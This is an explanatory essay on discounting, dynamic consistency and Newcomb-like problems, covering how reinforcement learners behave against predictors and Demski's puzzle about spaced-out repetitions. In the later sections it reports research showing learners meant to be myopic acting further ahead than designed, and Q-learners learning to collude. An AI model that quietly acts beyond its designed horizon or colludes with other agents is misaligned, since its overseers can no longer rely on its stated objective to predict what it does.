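# How spacing Newcomb-like problems apart makes any discounting agent defect, and why it would bind itself not to

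## Discounting, dynamic consistency and Newcomb's problem

An agent discounts the future when it gives a reward less weight the longer it has to wait for it. Suppose such an agent repeatedly faces the same choice, at long intervals. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both boxes. Each time, the agent takes the $1,000 and finds the opaque box empty, yet it would pay someone to stop it from taking the $1,000 in future rounds. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this puzzle in 2019, first in an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), and then in a post called "Defining Myopia".

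The agent's wish to bind itself is puzzling because it may discount exponentially, that is, by the same proportion for every unit of delay. Economists have known since the 1950s that exponential discounting keeps an agent's plans stable over time and that the other common ways of discounting do not. The theorem behind this result rests on an assumption about where rewards come from. A predictor can break that assumption, so an exponential discounter that wants to bind itself is not quite a counterexample to the theorem.

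### Discount functions

A discount function D(t) is the weight an agent now gives to a reward t units of time away, with D(0) = 1. If the agent expects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it values the stream today at r₀ + D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …

The exponential discount function is D(t) = δ^t, with a constant discount factor δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9 a year, $100 is worth $90 if it is one year off, $81 if two and $72.90 if three. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of the economic research, traces the model to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937, and calls it the working model of choice over time for much of the twentieth century. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) mentions mortality as one rationale for the model. An agent that has the same chance 1 − δ of dying at every step, and does not care what happens after its death,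 will weight rewards this way.

People do not seem to discount like that, and psychologists and economists have fitted other curves to their choices. The hyperbolic function is D(t) = 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means more impatience. It falls steeply at first and then flattens. With κ = 1 per week, the first week of waiting halves a reward's weight, while the wait from week ten to week eleven reduces the remaining weight by only a twelfth. The quasi-hyperbolic function has a similar shape, with D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^t for every later t, where β is between 0 and 1. It reduces the weight of all delayed rewards by the same factor β, and discounts exponentially among them. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and economists later applied it to a single person's choices.

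Strictly, these functions apply to utility, not money. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should discount a delayed payment at the market interest rate, however impatient they are to enjoy what it buys. Discussions of Newcomb's problem ignore this complication and treat a dollar as a unit of reward.

### How a plan comes undone

An agent is dynamically consistent if it will still prefer the plan it prefers now when the time to act comes, provided it learns nothing new in between. A runner who planned to train on Friday but stays home with a twisted ankle is not being inconsistent, because a sensible plan already allowed for injuries. Ericson and Laibson's definition accounts for new information by comparing preferences that depend on the state of the world. What the agent wants on Monday for Friday, given a certain state on Friday, has to match what it wants on Friday in that state.

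Hyperbolic discounters are dynamically inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter cite the well-known experimental finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. A hyperbolic discount function with κ = 1 per week reproduces these preferences.

| Weeks until the $20 is due | Value now of the $20 | Value now of the $50, due three weeks later |
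|---|---|---|
| 156 | $0.13 | $0.31 |
| 2 | $6.67 | $8.33 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 0 | $20.00 | $12.50 |

From three years away, the agent plans to wait for the $50. One week before the $20 is due, it values the two options equally, and after that it prefers the $20, although neither the rewards nor its information has changed. An exponential discounter never switches. It prefers the $50 at every distance if 50δ³ is more than 20, which means a weekly δ above about 0.74, and it prefers the $20 at every distance if δ is lower.

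A hyperbolic agent that foresees the switch has a reason to prevent it. Two weeks ahead, it values the $50 at $8.33 and the $20 at $6.67, so it would give up as much as $1.67 of immediate reward to bind its later choice. Economists call this strict preference for having fewer options in future a taste for commitment. Ericson and Laibson reserve the term for cases in which the agent isn't trying to influence anyone else's behaviour. Their definition includes a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet, but not a general who burns the bridge behind her own army to show the enemy that her soldiers will not retreat. The distinction is less clear for an agent that faces a predictor, because the predictor may observe the commitment and respond to it.

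They also note that choices can be inconsistent over time even when preferences are consistent. Someone may choose kale for tomorrow but ice cream for today only because resisting ice cream is unpleasant when it is within reach, and their preferences may be the same on both days. In the theorems, dynamic consistency is a property of preferences.

### Strotz's result

The classic treatment is the economist Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz imagined a person deciding how to spread the consumption of a fixed stock over time. The person makes the best plan as of today but can make a new one on any later day. Strotz asked when the later plans would confirm the first.

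Discounting can upset a plan only if the weight a person gives to a date depends on how far away it is. A person might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September because that day is their birthday. This weight belongs to the calendar date and stays the same as the date approaches. If the person instead gives 26 September little weight because it is months away, the weight grows as the months pass. Strotz therefore considered a person who applies the same function of distance at every date, and showed that such a person is sure to avoid inconsistency only if the function is exponential.

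The proof is short in discrete time. Let a smaller reward a fall due at time t and a larger reward b at time t + s, and let D be positive everywhere. Seen from time 0, the agent prefers to wait for b if

b·D(t + s) > a·D(t), that is, if D(t + s)/D(t) > a/b.

When time t arrives, the smaller reward is immediate and the larger one is s away. The agent now prefers to wait if D(s) > a/b. If D(t + s)/D(t) and D(s) are different numbers, someone can pick rewards whose ratio a/b lies between them, and with those rewards the agent reverses its preference. So an agent that never reverses, whatever the rewards, must have

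D(t + s) = D(t)·D(s) for all t and s.

Put s = 1 and write δ for D(1). Then D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ², and in general D(t) = δ^t.

The other direction is even easier to prove. At time τ, an exponential discounter gives a reward at time t the weight δ^(t−τ), which is its time-0 weight multiplied by δ^(−τ). This multiplier is positive and the same for every remaining reward, so it doesn't change how the plans rank. The best plan at time 0 is therefore still the best plan at time τ.

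In other words, the ratio D(t + s)/D(t) must depend only on the gap s, not on how far off the rewards are. For the hyperbolic agent in the table, the ratio across a three-week gap is 157/160, or about 0.98, from three years away, and 1/4 from no distance at all. The ratio of $20 to $50 is 0.4, which lies between the two. The quasi-hyperbolic function violates the condition only at the present, because the ratio across one period is βδ when the period starts now and δ when it starts later.

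Strotz worked in continuous time and derived the result using the calculus of variations, but he gave the same intuition. Under exponential discounting, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so someone who decided in 1956 how to divide their consumption between the two years has no reason to change the plan in 1957.

In Strotz's account, people whose discounting is not exponential may never notice the conflict, and so keep making plans and dropping them. He called these people spendthrifts. Those who do notice may precommit, often at a financial cost. They put money into Christmas savings clubs at poor rates of return, and Strotz himself chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. If they have no way to precommit, they may instead choose the best plan among those they will actually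 carry out, which he called consistent planning. Strotz saw nothing irrational in precommitment and wondered why there isn't more of it. He suggested that because people are uncertain about what they will want or what will turn up, they also pay to keep their options open. Ericson and Laibson still list it as an open question why people will usually pay so little to bind themselves, even in experiments designed to measure their wish to do so.

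Strotz's theorem is about stability and does not establish that anyone ought to discount exponentially, or at all. Many economists have nonetheless read it as a standard of rationality. The philosopher Craig Callender disputes that reading. He argues that circumstances can make non-exponential discounting rational, and that policy-makers should study those circumstances before trying to correct people's behavior. Demski's puzzle casts doubt on the same reading from the other direction, since its agent discounts exponentially and still defects, even though it would bind itself not to.

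### Reinforcement learning and discounting that changes with age

Strotz's consumer knows exactly what each plan will bring, whereas the agents in Demski's puzzle come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. At each step the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of the discounted return, r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, where δ is the discount factor (most of the field writes γ). The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. According to *Markov Decision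 Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023), one attraction of a constant discount factor is that the agent's preferences among policies never change with time.

Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's theorem to this setting, and dropped his requirement that the agent apply the same function from every date. A child may look ahead by months and an adult by decades, so let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives, at step k of its life, to a reward at step t. They call the agent time-consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are best by its weights at one step are also best by its weights at any other. Their theorem is that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α such that

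d(k, t) = α·d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the later weights must be the original ones rescaled. As in the argument above, rescaling cannot change the order of any two policies. If the later weights are not a rescaling, the relative weight of some two dates has changed, and an environment that offers a reward r at the earlier date or a reward of 1 at the later one will produce a reversal for a suitable r. Strotz's result is a special case. If the weights depend on distance alone, then d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t), and the theorem requires d(2, t + 1) = α·d(1, t + 1). Each weight is then 1/α times the one before it, which is exponential discounting.

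Some agents that Strotz's theorem excluded are consistent under the wider theorem. One example is an agent that counts every reward in full up to a fixed date and ignores everything afterwards. Another is an agent that always gives a reward at step t the weight 1/t². This second agent grows more far-sighted as it gets older. At step 10, it gives a reward at step 20 a quarter of the weight of an immediate one, but at step 100, the reward that gets a quarter of the weight is at step 200. The agent stays consistent because the weight it gives a reward depends only on the step at which the reward arrives.

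The theorem also rules out some agents, including some that discount exponentially at every moment. Gan and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the options are worth about 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, so the options are worth about 56.3 and 46.4, and it now prefers the 100. An agent that discounts exponentially is guaranteed to be consistent only if its discount factor stays the same.

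Another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples shows how badly an inconsistent agent can fare. An agent may stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Suppose it cares equally about the present step and the next one and not at all about anything later. At the first step it waits, since 2/3 at the next step beats 1/2 now. At the second step it waits again, since 3/4 beats 2/3. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 stops at the third step, as it planned at the start.

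An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game and reason backwards from what they will do, which is Strotz's consistent planning in another form. In a small example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent's preferred plan is worth 9 by its present weights, but its next self would abandon that plan halfway and leave it with 5. The agent therefore settles for a safe option worth 8, though it would give up as much as 1 in value for a way to bind its next self.

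All of these results assume that rewards depend on what the agent does and has done, and not on what somebody predicted it would do. Strotz let the utility of a plan depend in any way on past and future consumption, and allowed constraints of any complexity, provided that the date of planning affected neither, except that the past can no longer be changed. Lattimore and Hutter assume that the history so far and the present action fix the reward. When an agent reconsiders its plan at a later date, the same actions therefore still bring the same rewards, and only the weights on those rewards can have changed. A predictor that responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts breaks this assumption.

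### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and Robert Nozick (1969) published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being has prepared two boxes, and you have enormous confidence in its power to predict your choices. The transparent box holds k = $1,000, and the opaque box holds either M = $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor put M in the opaque box if it predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would two-box. The boxes are already prepared, and nothing you do now can change what is in them.

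| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor predicted. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice people make. Those who take one box then receive R·M on average, and those who take both receive k + (1 − R)·M. At R = 0.9, the averages are $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxing has the higher average whenever R is greater than ½(1 + k/M), which is 0.5005 for these sums, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), by the philosopher David Lewis, gives this threshold, although Lewis himself was a two-boxer.

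The case for taking both boxes starts from what your choice can cause. If the million is there, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is not, you get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Taking both leaves you $1,000 richer either way, and so $1,000 richer on average whatever probability you give to the million being there, because your choice does not change that probability. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates, and Lewis held that this settles the matter however reliable the predictor is.

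Each argument rests on a general theory of rational choice. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcome one should expect given that one performs them, while causal decision theory ranks them by the outcome that performing them would cause. In the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), the evidential theory maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact choose a, and the causal theory maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if something from outside set the act to a. The two quantities rank the options the same way in most everyday decisions. They rank them differently in Newcomb's problem because the act is correlated with the prediction but does not cause it.

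Nozick noticed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the split persists because people don't ask how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics, it can be accurate enough for the two theories to disagree, and Neal thinks that taking both boxes is plainly right. If it is nearly perfect, he argues, it must be simulating your thoughts, and you cannot tell whether you are the person in the room or the simulation whose choice will decide what goes into the box. In that case one-boxing has a good causal justification too. Not everyone will accept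 the view of consciousness that this second argument needs, but Demski's puzzle also depends heavily on what information the predictor has.

The words "cooperate" and "defect" come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Lewis explained why they fit. Two people in separate rooms are each offered $1,000, which they can take or leave. Each will also receive $1,000,000 if, and only if, the other leaves the $1,000. If both leave it, each gets $1,000,000. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which leaving the $1,000 is cooperating and taking it is defecting. For each person it is also Newcomb's problem, with the other person in the predictor's place. Whether each gets the million depends on the other's choice, which they cannot influence but which is correlated with their own because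 the two think similarly. So one-boxing corresponds to cooperating and two-boxing to defecting. Lewis added that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it.

Neal requires that only the money from a single episode count in a genuine Newcomb problem, so nobody may have a motive to influence what the predictor will expect of them next time. He remarks that this probably means no one can take part more than once. An agent that keeps meeting the same predictor does not satisfy this condition, so it is safer to say that it faces a Newcomb-like problem, meaning any choice whose payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's behaviour as well as on what the agent does. Leaving the $1,000 today cannot change what is in today's opaque box, but it may well lead the predictor to put a million dollars in the next one, if the predictor learns from the agent's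 choices. Even the strictest causal decision theorist can count that as a reason to take one box. The strength of that reason depends on how long the agent has to wait for the next box and how steeply it discounts the wait.

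## What a reward learner does when it meets a predictor

In the comment thread where the puzzle began, Kosoy claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will end up one-boxing if it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, because one-boxing gets it the money. She objected that decision theorists give the agent a complete model of the predictor and never ask how the agent got it. A realistic agent has to learn how the predictor behaves, which takes many rounds. Along the way it comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear, which is physically false, but an agent that acts on this belief does well.

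Kosoy's claim is true of only some predictors, and she drew a similar distinction later in the thread. She expected a learner to two-box against a predictor that analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices.

A value-based learner, the simplest kind of reward learner, keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action in each situation it can tell apart. After every round, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other one, which researchers call exploration. Without exploration, an unlucky early result could make it avoid a good action permanently.

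Let c₁ be the share of its one-boxing rounds in which the learner finds the opaque box full, and c₂ the share of its two-boxing rounds. Its estimate for one-boxing approaches c₁M and its estimate for two-boxing approaches k + c₂M, so one-boxing looks better if

(c₁ − c₂)M > k.

With the usual sums, one-boxing earns more on average if the box is full more often when the learner one-boxes than when it two-boxes, by more than 0.1 percentage points. Whether this gap exists depends on what the predictor can see.

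### A predictor that tracks the act

Suppose first that the predictor forecasts each choice, including exploratory ones, and is right with probability R. Then c₁ = R and c₂ = 1 − R, and the learner learns to one-box whenever R is above Lewis's threshold for the evidential argument. It does so by averaging the rewards that followed each choice, and needs no theory of rational choice.

Discounting makes no difference here because the contents of both boxes arrive at once, and the learner's choice today doesn't change its prospects for the next meeting. A learner that cares only about the present round will one-box as readily as a very patient one. Demski accepted this in the exchange with Kosoy and agreed that a perfect predictor poses no problem for a learner.

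It is less clear how a predictor could foresee an exploratory choice. Kosoy pointed out that perfect prediction requires either an agent that never randomises or a predictor with access to the agent's random bits. A predictor can have that access if the agent is a computer program that explores with a pseudo-random number generator, since anyone who knows the generator's starting value can calculate the whole sequence. If the program takes its random bits from an unpredictable physical process after the boxes are ready, even the best predictor can know only the probabilities.

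Nozick dealt with randomising players by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for them. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, since randomising is a common strategy in games. Under Nozick's rule, a learner that never stops exploring always randomises, so it would find the opaque box empty every time and learn to take the sure $1,000.

A predictor can be right most of the time and still give a learner no reason to one-box. In an example from Neal, half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and predicts one-boxing for the first and two-boxing for the second is right 80% of the time. But a player in the first group who knows this can work out that the million is in the box before making the random choice. For that player, c₁ and c₂ are both 1, and taking both boxes always adds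 $1,000.

### A predictor that tracks the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a practical case of the same thing. A company tests a self-driving car by choosing at random, each day, between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days turn out better. When the company then deploys the careful style widely, drivers learn that these cars never take risks and start to cut them off, so journeys take much longer than the test suggested. The test measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day but not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

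Bell and colleagues model such cases by generalising the Markov decision process. A Newcomblike decision process has finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor, but the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on the state and the action. The process also specifies what follows actions that the policy never takes, so it always determines what would happen if the agent departed from its policy just once. The environment may respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that an opponent responds rationally.

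Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study a similar extension in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do. They start by observing that, to perform well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever the environment's outputs depend on, which here includes the agent itself.

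Newcomb's problem becomes a process with a single state. Bell and colleagues use smaller sums, with 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. An agent that follows the policy takes the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is

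p·10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing, p | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, but the policy does worse down the table as two-boxing becomes more likely. A value-based learner makes only the first comparison because it can store estimates for actions but not for policies.

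Suppose a softmax learner, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise smoothly with their estimated rewards, starts out one-boxing 90% of the time. Two-boxing earns it 14 on average and one-boxing earns 9, so it shifts towards two-boxing. The predictor notices the shift and fills the box less often, which lowers both averages. Two-boxing still averages 5 more, so the learner keeps shifting until it almost always takes both boxes and earns about 5 a round, when consistent one-boxing would have earned 10. At every step it moves towards the action with the higher estimate, but its estimates don't show that the box is filled less often because its own policy has changed.

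With the standard amounts, the policy's average reward is pM + (1 − p)k, which is $1,000,000 when p is 1 and $1,000 when p is 0. The learner gives up the $999,000 difference for a steady advantage of $1,000. The exploration that would correct its mistakes in an ordinary environment leads it to the lower reward here. Discounting again isn't the cause, because only one round matters and Bell and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.

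### Ratifiable policies

The general result concerns what philosophers call ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Always two-boxing is ratifiable because the agent then faces an empty box, so two-boxing gets it 5 and one-boxing gets it nothing. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because the agent then faces a full box and would get 15 by taking both. Any mixture of the two also fails, because taking both boxes would still have the higher expected reward.

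Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that its chance of taking an action that looks inferior shrinks to zero, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took a worse action than another one available, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would move towards the better action, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second assumption if the learner tries every action infinitely often, adjusts its estimates at suitable rates, and faces an environment that responds continuously to its policy.

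Without the requirement of endless exploration, the learner's estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The policy then has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that never randomises meets this condition trivially, including always one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring early enough may therefore collect 10 forever, because it never finds out that two-boxing would yield 15.

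Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. The theorem doesn't settle that question, since it only describes what certain algorithms do. Ratifiable policies can be poor, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself, where only defection is ratifiable. They can also be optimal. Suppose two copies each choose a or b, and both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Three policies are then ratifiable, including always choosing a, which is the best available. Always choosing b is also ratifiable, so a learner may still end up with 1 instead of 2.

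### Learners that never settle

The theorem leaves open whether a learner settles on a policy. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but some learners never reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to the city where he predicts you will be. Survival is worth 10 and dying 0. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability ½, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner, which takes its favourite action except for a small probability ε of exploring, can never adopt this policy because it always favours one city. As ε shrinks, Death finds the learner nearly every time, and the learner's estimate of which city is safer keeps switching.

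A softmax learner can mix its actions. Bell and colleagues simulated one on a variant in which going to Aleppo is worth 5 even if Death is there, so the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner usually found this mixture if its choices became greedy slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture and learning pushes a softmax learner away from it. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles there. They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the learner's probabilities and a loss subtracts 10 times as much reward as a win adds. They could not prove it, but in their simulations the learners kept cycling between the three moves.

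Newcomb's problem can also keep an ε-greedy learner from settling on one action, and the learner earns more as a result. Suppose ε stays at 0.1, the learner estimates each action's value by averaging all its past rewards from that action, and the predictor knows the learner's current probabilities. While the learner favours one-boxing, one-boxing pays 9 and two-boxing pays 14, so it soon switches to favouring two-boxing. The payoffs then fall to 1 and 6. Because the learner now rarely one-boxes, its estimate for one-boxing stays near 9 while its estimate for two-boxing falls. It switches back when the estimate for two-boxing drops below the one for one-boxing. The two estimates balance when the learner favours one-boxing in about 83% of rounds, which earns it about 8.8 a round. A learner that favours two-boxing from the beginning never switches and earns 5.5.

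This behaviour is compatible with the theorem because the switching learner's policy never converges. Its averages combine rounds played under different policies, so they incidentally capture part of the policy's effect on the box. The result is unreliable because it depends on where the learner starts and how it updates its estimates. The claim that value-based learners two-box against a policy-tracking predictor is true only of learners whose policies converge.

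### An apparent slip in Demski's post

In his post, Demski sets up the puzzle with a predictor that knows about as much about the agent's behaviour as the agent does. He sets aside nearly infallible predictors because a learner can handle them easily. He writes that a learner needs to explore to have any good guarantees, but that with exploration "we tend to learn to 1-box", because doing so will seem independent of the predictor's predictions.

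The reason given supports the opposite conclusion. If the choice seems independent of the prediction, then c₁ equals c₂ and two-boxing looks better by k, so "1-box" is almost certainly a slip for "2-box". The next sentence of the post appears to contain the reverse slip. It describes an incentive to "2-box" for the sake of the future, then explains that a reputation for one-boxing brings higher payoffs. Swapping the two labels makes the passage coherent and consistent with the rest of the argument, in which two-boxing is the temptation at every meeting. The switching learner described above doesn't justify the original wording, because it often one-boxes as a result of estimates that do reflect a connection between its behaviour and the contents of the box.

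### An agent that compares policies

One way around the problem is to have the agent assign a value to each policy instead of each action. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It implements infra-Bayesianism, a framework Kosoy helped develop for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full.

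An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis and maximises its average reward across them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also decline to assign probabilities among some hypotheses, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. In the implementation, each hypothesis consists of a scaled probability distribution over histories and a constant. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their value to the constant instead of discarding it, so that the agent stays dynamically consistent.

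In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing from a list of candidates. A predictor of accuracy α, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this probability is p, as in the process of Bell and colleagues, and at α = 0.5 the predictor is guessing. The agent's average reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p. It rises with p if 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, so if the accuracy α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, so it earned the most any policy could. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policies, including the mixed ones, in Death in Damascus and in the coordination game with a and b.

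The result is less of an advance in learning than it may sound, because the agent starts with the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. Worst-case reasoning also adds little when everything is known, and the agent appears to succeed because it compares whole policies. The experiment doesn't test the special update rule, because the agent's beliefs don't change between episodes.

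Aryal and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept. It handles only stateless problems, in which one round has no effect on the next, and only small sets of hypotheses. They leave decisions that unfold over several steps to future work, so the system doesn't cover an agent that has to weigh this round's $1,000 against the contents of a later box.

### A predictor that tracks the record

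The third kind of predictor predicts only from the agent's past choices, without access to the act or the policy. In the simplest case, it predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, so each choice determines what will be in the next box.

| Last choice | Choice now | Reward now | Opaque box next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | Full |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 | Empty |
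| Both boxes | One box | $0 | Full |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 | Empty |

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with two states. The state is the agent's record, here its last choice. In every row, the record and the present choice together determine the reward and the next record, so the policy is no longer a separate input. The usual guarantees for Q-learning therefore apply again, and a learner that keeps separate estimates for each state will, with enough exploration, find the best policy for its discount factor.

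The learner finds out what a reputation is worth. This example uses the smaller sums again and counts a reward at the next meeting as 0.9 of a reward today. After a one-boxing round, the learner's estimates approach 100 for one-boxing and 96 for two-boxing. After a two-boxing round, they approach 90 and 86. One-boxing is ahead by 4 in both states because it gives up 5 now and adds 10, worth 9 today, to the next opaque box. Even a learner with a bad record will accept an empty box once to repair its record. If rewards at the next meeting counted for nothing, the learner would take both boxes every time.

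All this assumes that the learner tracks its record. Suppose it keeps one pair of estimates and ignores what it did last time. If it has been one-boxing with a steady probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p whatever it does now, which is the problem Bell and colleagues analyse. The benefit of one-boxing today arrives a round late, and the learner credits it to whichever action it takes then. So a forgetful learner may be unable to distinguish a predictor that sees only its record from one that sees its policy. Longer records make tracking harder. If the predictor used the last ten choices, the learner would need to distinguish 1,024 states instead of two.

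Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward but gives it a cooperative opponent later, just as one-boxing fills the next box. They set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was meant to care only about the present reward and always defect, but Q-learning sometimes cooperated anyway. The switching between stale estimates described earlier is a plausible explanation, since a run of defections lowers the estimate for defecting before the learner has tried cooperating again.

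Cooperation also appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as a second layer. This method runs many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best-performing fifth. Over an interval, a learner that cooperates with its future self earns more than one that defects, so selection favours cooperators even though no learner's own objective gives any weight to the future. Krueger and colleagues regarded this as a fault, because designers may choose short-sighted learners to stop them from reshaping their environment. They could remove the effect in this game by moving the learners among several copies of it, so that none faced the results of its own earlier choices. A system's discount factor may therefore not reveal how far ahead its training has taught it to act.

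Learners that do respond to the previous round can learn to cooperate in the more familiar way. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes pairs of Q-learners that start by always defecting and reach a cooperative policy called Pavlov, which repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly. This happens at a discount factor of 0.6 if their initial estimates are suitably optimistic, and it happens sooner when the reward for cooperation is higher. The analogy with Newcomb's problem is loose because the opponent is also learning, whereas a record predictor follows a fixed rule.

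Kosoy expected a learner to one-box against a predictor that learns from its choices, because the learner can discover that one-boxing often enough leads the predictor to fill the box. She was thinking of agents that barely discount the future. Demski asked what happens if the next box is so far in the future that the agent would rather have the $1,000 now.

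## How spacing makes two-boxing the better choice each time

In "Defining Myopia", Demski claimed that for any discount function, the problems can be spaced far enough apart that the agent prefers to two-box and take the $1,000 every time. He didn't prove this. A proof is easy for exponential discounting, but a hyperbolic discounter can be an exception if the predictor has a long memory.

### The break-even spacing

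Take the record predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Two-boxing gains the agent k now, and one-boxing fills the next opaque box, which gains it M after time T. The gain is M whether the agent takes one box or both at that next meeting, and its choice there will settle what goes into the box after that. Today's choice therefore makes no difference beyond the next meeting, and the agent has only two amounts to compare, k now and M at a distance of T. One-boxing pays if

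D(T) ≥ k/M,

and two-boxing is strictly better if D(T) is smaller. This is true for every discount function, and for an agent with a bad record as much as for one with a good record.

For an exponential discounter, D(T) = δ^T, so the break-even spacing is

T* = ln(M/k) / ln(1/δ).

With δ = 0.99 a day and the standard sums, T* is about 687 days. The next million is worth $1,003 to the agent now if it is 687 days away and $993 if it is 688 days away, so the extra day changes the agent's choice. With M = 10 and k = 5, T* is about 69 days.

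A discount factor of 0.99 a day is steep, since it gives a reward one year away only 2.6% of the weight of an immediate one. An agent with a more ordinary factor of 0.95 a year would two-box for the standard sums only if its meetings were at least about 135 years apart.

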